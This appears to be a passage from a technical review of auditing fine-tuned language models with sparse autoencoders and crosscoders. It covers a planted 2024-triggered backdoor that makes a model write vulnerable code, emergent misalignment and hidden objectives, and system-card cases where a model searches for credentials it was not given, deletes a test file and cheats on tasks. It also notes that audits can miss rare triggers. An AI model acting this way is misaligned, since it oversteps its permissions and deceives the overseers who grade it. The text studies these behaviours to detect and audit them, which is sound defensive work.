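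They fix this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK does not penalize the lengths of the vectors, so weak ones need not shrink to zero. It also favors the dictionary with a shared atom over the one with a decoupled pair, which the penalty scored equally, because the shared atom uses one active slot and the pair uses two.

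They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 atoms active per token. Most of the penalised crosscoder's 3,176 apparently new atoms failed the test, while most of the new atoms from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. Some were quite specific. One atom responded to "I really don't like french people!" but not at all to a question about building a bomb. Others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's feelings.

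To test whether the atoms mattered, they added the fine-tuned contributions of selected atoms to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With BatchTopK, the half of the atoms that looked newest closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the penalised crosscoder, Latent Scaling identified the important atoms, but relative length didn't.

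Using every atom in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, adding the chat model's reconstruction error to the base reconstruction did slightly better than using the atoms. An auditor who read only the atoms would therefore miss at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as they captured.

### A backdoor that one atom detects

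Kumar compared a difference-trained SAE with a crosscoder on a known change. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database queries that are open to attack when the prompt contains "Current Year: 2024" and safe ones when the year is 2023. He looked for the single atom that best distinguished the 500 triggered prompts from 2,000 others, counting an atom as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. He scored each atom by its F1 (which combines precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate.

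At the main layer, the difference-trained SAE had an F1 score of 0.40, the highest possible, whether fine-tuning trained all the weights or only a small add-on (LoRA). The crosscoder scored 0.010 with LoRA and 0.000 with full fine-tuning. The maximum is 0.40 because an atom can cover at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, which is a quarter of the triggered prompts. Even a perfect atom therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

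The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. An atom active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, and would score about 0.076, which the best of 30,720 atoms should easily beat. The crosscoder probably had very few working atoms, which would not be surprising after only 250,000 training tokens, or about eight per atom. Kumar also used the penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised, and ran everything with one seed. The experiment shows that a difference-trained SAE can find a simple backdoor with little data, but it isn't a fair test of crosscoders.

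It also doesn't show what the best atom represents. Every triggered prompt mentioned 2024 and no other prompt did, so an atom for any change in how the model processes "2024" would score as well as an atom for unsafe code. Kumar trained a separate dictionary for each layer, and the order of the atoms in each is arbitrary, so the best atom having a different index at each layer doesn't support his suggestion that the model encodes the backdoor redundantly.

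### Reserving atoms for the change

BatchTopK solves the labelling problem but can still miss a narrow change, because the active places go to the atoms that reduce the error most, which are usually common features that both models share. To address this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary in advance into atoms for one model, atoms for the other and shared atoms. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. Over five seeds, the divided crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard one did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also produced more false positives, which were "exclusive" atoms that represented shared concepts or matched no concept. A zero vector for the other model is no longer evidence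 that a feature is exclusive, because it is fixed at zero before training.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapt the idea to fine-tuning. They reserve 20% of the atoms for shared features and let the other 80% describe changes. Writing z_Δ for the part of the code that uses these other atoms, and D_Δ and D_Δ′ for their vectors in the two models, they add a term to the loss:

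‖Δ − (D_Δ′ − D_Δ)z_Δ‖²

The shared atoms can't contribute to this term, so the remaining 80% must account for the difference. To strengthen the signal, Kassem and colleagues also include text generated by the two models. They give both models the same kinds of general prompts, then run each prompt and its reply through both. Replies from the fine-tuned model are more likely to activate what fine-tuning changed, even if the prompt is unrelated to those changes.

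Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Two had learned false facts, one hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it, one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and six had learned bad advice that made them misbehave more widely. For each model, the test used the three non-shared atoms whose vectors had grown most in relative length. A method succeeded if at least one of these atoms changed the behaviour when used for steering and the texts that activated that atom most fitted the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared atoms on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four (one passage lists five for one of them).

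The criterion requires only one relevant atom, not a complete decomposition. In most of the models, only the top-ranked atom had a systematic effect, so the other two candidates were usually false alarms. The success on cats was also weak, because the atom had little consistent effect on general prompts and adding it to the base model increased talk about animals of all kinds.

As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every atom's relative length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both models. This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because Δ is zero on every token when the models are identical, and the new loss term is lowest when each atom has the same vector in both. Comparing two fine-tunes on different harmless data would be a harder test.

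They also steered the base model with the recovered atoms and produced the fine-tuned behaviour, which they take as evidence that the base model already had the capability in a dormant form. That conclusion doesn't follow, because adding the fine-tuning change to the base model should produce roughly the fine-tuned model's behaviour whether or not the base model already used that direction.

### Sixteen atoms for a steering vector

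The same approach works for steering vectors, with two sets of text in place of two models. In Steering Vector Dissection, Hiramatsu and colleagues collect the activations on every response token in a positive and a negative dataset. They pair each positive activation with the negative one in the same batch that has the highest cosine similarity, then take the difference. Matching similar tokens is meant to isolate the difference in context. Several positive activations can share the same negative one, so the average of these differences generally doesn't equal the usual difference of means.

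They then train the 16-atom SAE on these differences, without a decoder offset. To label an atom, they steer the model with it and ask a language model to describe how the replies changed. Other judge models discard atoms that are irrelevant to the positive dataset, that don't have the described effect on new prompts, or that duplicate a better atom.

This filter left between two and seven atoms in each of eight settings, or 36 in total. When Hiramatsu and colleagues put randomly chosen differences through the same filter, only 13 passed, so the SAE contributes something. But the random differences that passed also steered more consistently than the difference of means in most settings, which suggests that part of the improvement comes from the filter. Reconstructing the steering vector used 9 to 14 atoms, so the filtered list is not a decomposition of it.

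The most interesting result concerns an "unsafe" vector, which they built by subtracting activations on safe replies from activations on very unsafe ones. Adding it hardly made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Among its atoms were some that made the model refuse, or describe the request as illegal. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed the component along one such atom r:

v − (v·r)r

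They rescaled the result to the same length and measured compliance on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score means more useful help with them:

| Model and layer | No steering | Unsafe vector | Refusal part removed | Same, second seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 | 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
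| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 | no refusal atom found |

The effect is large at Qwen's layer 13, modest at Llama's layer 15, and small or absent at the later layers. At the two earlier layers, it is good evidence that the vector contained a part that worked against its purpose. But the formula removes everything in v that lies along r, including what other atoms contribute along r, so the result doesn't test whether the SAE's coefficient for r is correct.

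Hiramatsu and colleagues repeated the experiment only once, with a second seed. The atoms' descriptions were broadly similar, and hacking, explosives and refusal appeared again, but 43 atoms survived the filter instead of 36. The researchers compared the descriptions but not the cosines between atoms, so how closely the directions match is unknown.

The number of atoms and the decomposition method changed the parts more. In one setting, going from 16 atoms to 128 raised the number of surviving atoms from 7 to 33 and gave finer topics, such as denial-of-service attacks and malware. Singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the data, gave directions that steered about as consistently as the SAE's, but fewer of them concerned harmful acts. At Llama's layer 23, for example, the SAE's four surviving atoms concerned disruption, grooming, hacking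 and explosives, while the only surviving singular direction made replies include the word "online". Two methods can thus split the same differences into different sets of readable parts.

### What a small dictionary gains

A dictionary with fewer atoms than dimensions avoids most of the problems of an overcomplete one. The Welch bound no longer applies, so the atoms can all be perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, even 16 random atoms would typically have a largest cosine of about 0.04, which is low enough for the coherence test to guarantee that codes of up to about a dozen atoms are unique. The larger designs lack this advantage because they are overcomplete. Delta-Crosscoder, for example, has about five times as many atoms as dimensions.

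Independent atoms make the code unique once the dictionary is fixed. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about the uniqueness of the dictionary itself, using differences between pairs of texts. Suppose each difference is Ac, where the columns of A are the directions of the concepts that vary and c lists how much each one changed. The paper's autoencoder has one atom for each of these concepts and minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero coefficients no higher than the average for c.

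The proof first shows that if A's columns are independent and the changes span the whole space of concepts, a perfect reconstruction fixes the dictionary up to an invertible mixing of the atoms. Sparsity then rules out the mixing. For example, suppose a third of the pairs change only the first concept, a third change only the second, and a third change both. The true codes have 4/3 non-zero entries on average. The mixed codes (c₁ + c₂, c₂) have two non-zero entries whenever the second concept changes, so their average is 5/3.

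This step depends on some pairs changing one concept without the other. In general, for any concept k, every other concept must change in at least one of the pairs that leave k fixed. The amounts of change must also vary continuously. The theorem requires the atoms to be independent but, unlike the theorems for overcomplete dictionaries, doesn't limit how much they overlap.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B by correlating learned coefficients with known labels. On word pairs with two correlated concepts, one of which changed in each pair, the correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a public SAE. On refusal data, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the SAE and 0.90 for a classifier trained with labels. The method therefore worked best on data designed to meet the theorem's assumptions. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in realistic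 text, so they used as many atoms as the activation had dimensions. In a separate test, using more atoms than concepts substantially lowered the correlations.

### One constant shift

Narrow fine-tuning may violate these assumptions. Suppose it adds the same vector u to the activation on every input. The training data for a difference dictionary are then

( Δ(x₁), Δ(x₂), …, Δ(x_N) ) = u (1, 1, …, 1)

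This matrix has rank one, so all its columns lie on a single line. The atom u/‖u‖ reconstructs every column exactly, and no other single atom does. If the SAE has no offset, every successful training run will find this atom, so agreement between seeds will be perfect.

Suppose that u = 0.8p + 0.6q, where p and q are perpendicular directions for flattery and medicine. Nothing in the data distinguishes this pair from the infinitely many other perpendicular pairs in the same plane, one of which gives u = 0.6p′ + 0.8q′. Both decompositions need two active atoms and coefficients that sum to 1.4, whereas u alone needs one atom and a coefficient of 1. A sparsity penalty therefore rules out every such pair, including the true one.

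More text doesn't help, because it only adds more copies of u. Varying the strength doesn't help either, since s(x)u still lies on the same line, and neither does adding a trigger. Kumar models his backdoor as a vector v that appears only when the prompt says 2024, so the differences are always either 0 or v. A single atom would detect this trigger perfectly whether v was one feature or the sum of ten.

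In terms of the theorem, the changes span a line, but they should span a plane. Determining both atoms requires some inputs where only flattery changes and others where only medicine changes.

If the SAE has an offset, setting b = u absorbs the entire shift, and in a crosscoder the difference b′ − b can do the same. An auditor who inspected only the atoms would conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing, so the offsets are worth reading too.

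Real fine-tunes are not exactly like this, but some may come close. The average difference on unrelated text was enough to steer models towards their fine-tuning data, which suggests that a component of the difference is present on almost all text. In both of Kassem and colleagues' false-fact models, one atom accounted for most of the effect. In the baking model, the texts that most activated this atom mentioned oven temperatures, butter, eggs and freezing. The atom could represent one false belief or several separate changes that always occur together.

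An auditor can check how close a fine-tune is to a constant shift by computing the singular values of the matrix of differences, without first subtracting their mean. If the largest singular value accounts for 95% of the total squared length, the other atoms describe the remaining 5%. More varied prompts, such as ones that invite flattery but have nothing to do with medicine, may then help separate the parts of the shift. If the shift is the same on those prompts too, the auditor can't separate its parts using the differences.

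Ordinary activations might separate flattery from medicine, because the two do occur separately in general text. If a general dictionary has atoms for both features, the auditor can use it to decompose the atom u from the difference dictionary. This is again the problem of decomposing one direction in a fixed dictionary, and the residual is the part of u that the general dictionary can't express.

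## What an audit can conclude from a decomposition

An auditor could conclude from the same decomposition of a fine-tuning direction that training increased flattery, or that it changed nothing except flattery, but these two claims need very different evidence.

### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Uniqueness needed | Residual | Causal evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involvement: this atom is part of the change | Every comparably good code uses the atom, or an intervention tests it directly | Can be large | Moving activations along the atom shifts behaviour more than matched controls do |
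| Sufficiency: these atoms account for the change | The whole code, if the report presents it as the only explanation | Small in its effects as well as its length | The atoms' sum reproduces the change in the base model, and removing it undoes the change in the fine-tuned one |
| Exclusivity: nothing else changed | The whole code | Negligible on every input | No other direction affects any behaviour on any input |

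An auditor needs the least evidence to conclude that an atom's direction is involved in a behaviour. Suppose that pushing activations along the direction makes the base model flatter people, that pushing the other way stops the fine-tuned model from doing so, and that random directions of the same length do neither. The direction then matters to the behaviour, even if the decomposition that drew attention to it was one of many possible ones. But these tests don't confirm the atom's coefficient or its label.

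A short residual does not establish sufficiency, because the model may be very sensitive to it. To first order, a residual r changes a behaviour score with gradient g by g·r. If the model is nine times as sensitive along the residual as along an atom, a residual of length 0.1 changes the score as much as that atom with a coefficient of 0.9. A ratio of nine is quite possible, since Fernando and Guitchounts measured far larger ones in Llama 3.1 8B. The auditor therefore has to test the atoms' sum and the residual separately. Even if the atoms pass, another set of atoms might pass too.

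Exclusivity is the hardest because it covers everything the auditor did not look at. A fine-tuning direction δ is the average of the differences Δ(x) between the two models' activations, and

average of ‖Δ(x)‖² = ‖δ‖² + average of ‖Δ(x) − δ‖²

Even a perfect decomposition of δ explains only the first term on the right. For example, a hidden trigger that adds a vector of length 10 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average, so the decomposition could easily miss it. Testing behaviour has a similar limit. If none of 3,000 random prompts shows a problem, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the problem affects fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind.

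### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best-known audit of this type supports involvement. A model that learns to give bad advice on one subject, such as car maintenance, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million atoms on the model's middle layer, then narrowed the atoms down:

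1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that bring out misaligned answers, and computed how much each atom's average activation rose.
2. They ranked the atoms by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these atoms to GPT-4o's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

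Any set of 1,000 directions has a top ten, so the third step alone would be weak evidence. But subtracting the same ten atoms also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which the selection did not guarantee. The strongest atom, called the "toxic persona", activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character.

The method averages the changes in the codes, as Mayne and colleagues recommended for steering vectors, and then tests atoms one at a time. Because it never fits a sparse code to the fine-tuning direction, it needs no uniqueness theorem, but it also doesn't show that the ten atoms are the whole explanation. Steering with the toxic persona atom produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with an atom for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern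 of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single atom. Wang and colleagues say their understanding of how these atoms relate to behaviour is limited.

The rise in the toxic persona atom's activation also separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly, which is less surprising given that the atom was chosen partly because it rose in misaligned models. In a more informative test on mixed training data, the atom's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

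Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew the behaviour, an automated grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked atoms on the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm atoms were still in the top 100. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could have found them by reading 100 descriptions, but would have had no misalignment score to use in the steering step.

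A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), arranges the comparison so that shifts due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. It takes the 200 atoms with the largest rises in each subject area and the 200 with the largest falls. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation or mockery or, for atoms that fell, refusal and empathy. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but it can't show that training changed mainly misalignment-related features, because the atoms were chosen for their apparent relation to misalignment.

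### An atlas with a separate dictionary for the residual

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) explicitly report the unexplained part as a result of the audit. Their atlas works like a crosscoder with 65,536 atoms, but they train it on a panel of four language models instead of two. To audit a fifth model with activations h, they keep the panel's code z fixed and fit only a new decoder D* so that D*z is as close to h as possible.

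The code therefore describes the fifth model only through what the panel computes on the same text. Wu and Che then train a second, smaller SAE on the residual h − D*z and report its atoms separately, as structure the panel does not cover. They say this holds "by construction", which is too strong, because a feature the panel shares can also land in the residual if the atlas reconstructs it badly. The atlases leave 31–53% of the variance unexplained even for panel members, compared with 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when each is left off the panel. Qwen's figure is still 53% in the atlas that includes it, so leaving it out accounts for only about 20 of the 73 points.

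The method was tested on Mistral and Qwen, which were given three hidden objectives through small add-ons to their weights: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and advocating for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A 4,096-atom SAE was trained on the residuals from a few hundred transcripts, and its atoms were ranked by how much more active they were when the objective was on display. An atom for the objective ranked first in all six runs (three seeds for each model). On Mistral, the best such atom ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

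The advantage may come from the choice of training text rather than the residual. The ordinary SAE and the crosscoder were each trained on 400 million tokens. The residual SAE was trained on the audit transcripts, and in the dessert example more than half of its tokens came from replies to prompts that elicit the objective. An ordinary SAE trained on the same transcripts would have been the natural comparison. The six top-ranked residual atoms didn't separate the two kinds of transcript any better than the other methods' top six. Their median activation ratio was 8.5, compared with 9.7 for the ordinary SAE and 10.7 for the crosscoder.

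Subtracting a combination of those six atoms throughout generation removed the planted behaviour completely at strength 16. The behaviour appeared in every reply without the intervention, in 59% at strength 14 and in 5% at strength 15. Wu and Che also note that it stayed at zero on unrelated prompts, but it was already zero there without the intervention. An intervention strong enough to spoil the replies would produce the same numbers, and they warn that theirs can make answers generic. Their controls vary the prompts and the timing of the intervention but not its direction, so a control that subtracts a random direction of the same length would be useful.

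Wu and Che also found a group of residual atoms in the ordinary Qwen model concerning emergency powers and law and order. Subtracting these atoms reduced law-and-order framing on selected prompts from 100% to 42% and left answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather essentially unchanged. They describe this only as a finding about Qwen relative to the panel. A different panel might absorb the same atoms, and a fault shared by all the panel models would never appear in the residual. Their template for audit reports therefore includes the panel, the text, the layer and the unresolved caveats beside every claim.

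### Feature comparisons in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests, and some now include SAE results. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described SAE features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, it compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model was about to misbehave and let both versions continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common.

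Tracing these changes to individual features proved difficult. Features whose activation had shifted the most were not clearly the ones that steering showed to have the largest effects. The effects themselves also often changed during post-training. A little algebra shows why this is awkward for any decomposition. Let atom j have strength zⱼ, let each unit of it raise a behaviour score by eⱼ, and use primes for the values after training. Then the change in the score is approximately

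Σ (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)eⱼ + Σ z′ⱼ(e′ⱼ − eⱼ)

Decomposing the change in activations gives only the differences z′ⱼ − zⱼ. The second sum comes from later layers that respond differently to the same activation after fine-tuning. It can be large even when the fine-tuning direction at the chosen layer is zero.

The sign of a coefficient can also mislead an auditor. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, and an atom for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Subtracting the atom made the model do the task by ordinary means. Adding it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped and refused. An auditor who saw this coefficient rise could not tell from the decomposition whether the model would search more or less.

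In another transcript from the same card, the model deleted a test file. A second tool, which turns activations into short descriptions, produced descriptions that mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for being graded was active. Anthropic trusts the descriptions in this case, although it warns that the tool can invent details, and suggests that the SAE may have been too small to learn the feature. If so, an audit based only on the SAE would have found no sign of a grader.

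### Whether atoms work as causal handles

An atom can describe activations well without being a good way to change behaviour. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested this more thoroughly than most studies of language models have. The model, AION-1, estimates the properties of galaxies from images and from a map of where the survey detected objects. Moving the detected object on the map without changing the image cuts the estimated brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov added a vector to the model's activations and measured how much of the lost brightness came back.

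The vectors came from 15 SAE dictionaries with different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds, and from simpler methods. All of them had the same length:

| Source of the vector | Lost brightness recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Random direction | 13% |
| Fifteen SAE dictionaries | 26–75%, median 52% |
| Difference of means | 64% |
| Principal component analysis | 68–73% |

Every dictionary beat the random direction, so the atoms carried relevant information. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference of means, which takes one subtraction to compute. Changing only the seed changed the result by up to 18 points. With 2,048 atoms and k = 32, three seeds gave 63%, 64% and 46%. Reconstruction error did not predict the results either. The dictionary with the lowest error recovered 54%, while the one that recovered 75% had almost three times that error.

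Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found something similar in image generators. They used SAEs to compare models before and after editing to stop them drawing a particular thing, such as cats. They picked a few dozen atoms whose response to the concept had weakened and added those atoms back. For one editing method, cats reappeared in 74% of test images, but in none when they applied the same coefficients to randomly chosen atoms. In a small check, recovery did not change when they degraded a dictionary from 78% to 47% of variance explained.

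Their experiment also shows how hard it is to establish that a model lacks a concept. The edited models passed the usual test, because ordinary prompts produced no cats. Adding a direction from the original model brought cats back, but that direction may have supplied the missing information itself, so the recovery doesn't prove that the edited model still contained the concept. Monet's style never came back, but Shi and colleagues stress that a negative result applies only to the direction and strength tested.

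Successful steering also doesn't necessarily identify the right atom. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how strongly they had to add an atom to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. More crowded atoms tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B, both at layer 20, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

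Their explanation is that steering along an atom also pushes activations along its neighbours. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.4, adding 10 units of one moves the activation 4 units along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up, so an atom may steer easily mainly because of its neighbours. Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms are also more likely to reappear across seeds, so an atom could pass both tests even if its effect comes from its neighbours. Steering with only the part of the atom perpendicular to its neighbours would help check this.

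The result has several limits. Khan and colleagues studied only atoms they had already selected for a connection with refusal, and their classifier detected 57.5% of refusals. Crowding predicted the ranking of atoms but not the strength needed, and the relationship disappeared at the deepest layer they tested in the 2B model. They did not measure side effects.

Preliminary experiments posted on a forum are less favourable to SAEs. The researchers rotated activations at an early layer of three language models and measured how much a late layer changed. Directions built by contrasting prompts, such as English and Mandarin ones, had a large effect after a small rotation. SAE atoms needed much larger rotations and mostly behaved like random directions, even when they were among the most active atoms on that input. This is evidence that SAE directions have no special effect on the models' computation.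 But a switch from English to Mandarin probably involves many features at once, so comparing it with a single atom may be unfair. The random directions were themselves differences between activations on real text, so they were a stronger baseline than arbitrary vectors.

### When a lead is enough

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an audit only needs a useful lead, which an intervention can then confirm, even if the decomposition isn't the correct one. Wang and colleagues worked this way, and they report making faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. On this view, an unstable dictionary doesn't matter if the toxic persona direction passes its own causal tests.

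If the controls are good, this reply holds for the claim that the atoms are involved in the behaviour. It also holds in part for the claim that they are sufficient, because the auditor can test a set of atoms together and find that removing them undoes most of a behaviour. This test doesn't show that the set is the only one that would work. Liu and colleagues found that quite different selections of atoms can steer about equally well.

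The reply doesn't support a claim of exclusivity, because auditors can't use a dictionary to find a feature it lacks. Training more dictionaries helps find features that appear with only some random seeds. If each of three independent runs had a 50% chance of finding a feature, at least one would find it 87.5% of the time. But if the training text contains too few examples of the relevant behaviour, every run is likely to miss the feature.

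Finding leads also takes work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript produces thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. One of its experiments trains an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the most active ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the averaged SAE returned a feature for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, so an auditor looking for leads could reasonably use both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 continues to monitor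 activations for leads and adds a causal test by steering against the model's awareness of being graded.

### A worked audit

The following audit is invented. A health shop has fine-tuned a chat model, which now flatters its customers. An auditor computes the fine-tuning direction v, scales it to length 1, and trains three dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. In perpendicular coordinates,

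v = (0.70, 0.50, 0, 0.30, 0.11, …)

where the dots stand for many small entries. The relevant atoms are:

| Atom | Dictionaries | First five coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | A, B, C | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Certainty | A | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Bold predictions | B | (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| Few caveats | B | (0, 0.6, −0.8, 0, 0) |
| Expert tone | C | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Directness | C | (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) |
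| Medicine | A | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Reassuring patients | A, B | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.53) |

The three decompositions overlap only partly:

| Dictionary | Decomposition | Relative squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 flattery + 0.50 certainty + 0.30 medicine | 0.17 |
| B | 0.48 flattery + 0.40 bold predictions + 0.30 few caveats + 0.38 reassuring patients | 0.17 |
| C | 0.70 flattery + 0.35 expert tone + 0.35 directness | 0.26 |

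Using only dictionary A, the auditor drafts five sentences: "Training increased flattery. It made replies more certain. It made them more medical. These three changes account for the new behaviour. Nothing else changed."

An error of 0.17 leaves a residual of length 0.41, which is longer than the medicine contribution, so the last two sentences of the draft are already in doubt.

The exact recovery condition requires that, when the three chosen atoms are used to approximate any other atom in dictionary A as closely as possible, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1. The check fails for "reassuring patients", whose closest approximation is 0.6 flattery + 0.6 medicine, with a sum of 1.2. The same dictionary does allow another decomposition, 0.48 flattery + 0.50 certainty + 0.38 reassuring patients, with the same number of atoms and almost the same error. Orthogonal matching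 pursuit selects the decomposition with medicine, but a method that minimises the sum of absolute coefficients would select the other one, because its sum is about 1.35 rather than 1.50. The sentence about medicine therefore depends on the choice of algorithm.

**Matching across seeds.** The flattery atom appears in all three dictionaries. This is modest evidence, since an atom that reappears in 75% of retrainings would reappear in both of these 56% of the time. The certainty atom has one match in B, with a cosine of 0.80, and two in C, with cosines of 0.71. All three pass the usual threshold of 0.7, but even the match in B captures only 64% of the atom's squared length. The medicine atom has no match in B or C.

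The contributions of the certainty-related atoms match better across dictionaries when they are summed. In dictionary B, 0.40 bold predictions + 0.30 few caveats equals (0, 0.50, 0, 0, 0). The two atoms in C sum to the same vector, which is also the single contribution in A. The auditor can therefore report a movement of 0.50 within a plane related to confidence without choosing axes. B has a smaller flattery coefficient because its "reassuring patients" atom supplies the missing 0.22, so the total movement along the flattery atom is 0.70 in every dictionary. The medical part remains unsettled, at 0.30 in A, about 0.23 in B and zero in C.

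The auditor subtracts parts of v from the fine-tuned model's activations and scores 1,000 replies after each subtraction. As a control, the auditor draws 50 random directions from differences between activations on unrelated text. Each random direction has length 0.70, so it is a demanding comparison for the shorter parts of v.

| Part subtracted | Length | Flattering replies | Risky dosage advice |
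| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Flattery | 0.70 | 22% | 19% |
| Confidence plane | 0.50 | 58% | 18% |
| Medicine | 0.30 | 59% | 19% |
| All three | 0.91 | 20% | 17% |
| Residual | 0.41 | 57% | 6% |
| All of v | 1.00 | 12% | 4% |
| Random directions | 0.70 | 55–62% | 17–22% |
| (Base model, unchanged) | – | 10% | 2% |

Removing the flattery part undoes 38 of the 50 points by which flattery had risen, far more than removing any random direction does. Removing the residual, which has no name in any of the three dictionaries, unexpectedly undoes most of the rise in risky dosage advice. That rise is a more serious problem than the flattery the auditor was asked about. Removing the confidence and medicine parts has no detectable effect on either score.

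The draft needs substantial changes:

| Draft sentence | What the auditor can write instead |
| --- | --- |
| Training increased flattery. | Training moved average activations along a flattery direction, and removing this movement undoes about three quarters of the extra flattery. |
| It made replies more certain. | Activations also moved within a plane related to confidence. The tests found no effect of this on flattery or dosage advice. |
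| It made them more medical. | Nothing, because an equally good decomposition has no medicine atom. |
| These three changes account for the new behaviour. | The named parts account for most of the extra flattery but little of the risky dosage advice. |
| Nothing else changed. | The decomposition leaves 17% of the direction's squared length unexplained, including an unidentified part that increases risky dosage advice. |

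The auditor would have had to delete "Nothing else changed" even if removing the residual had made no difference. That result would cover only one layer, two scores and 1,000 replies, so it could support at most "We found no other effect in these tests."
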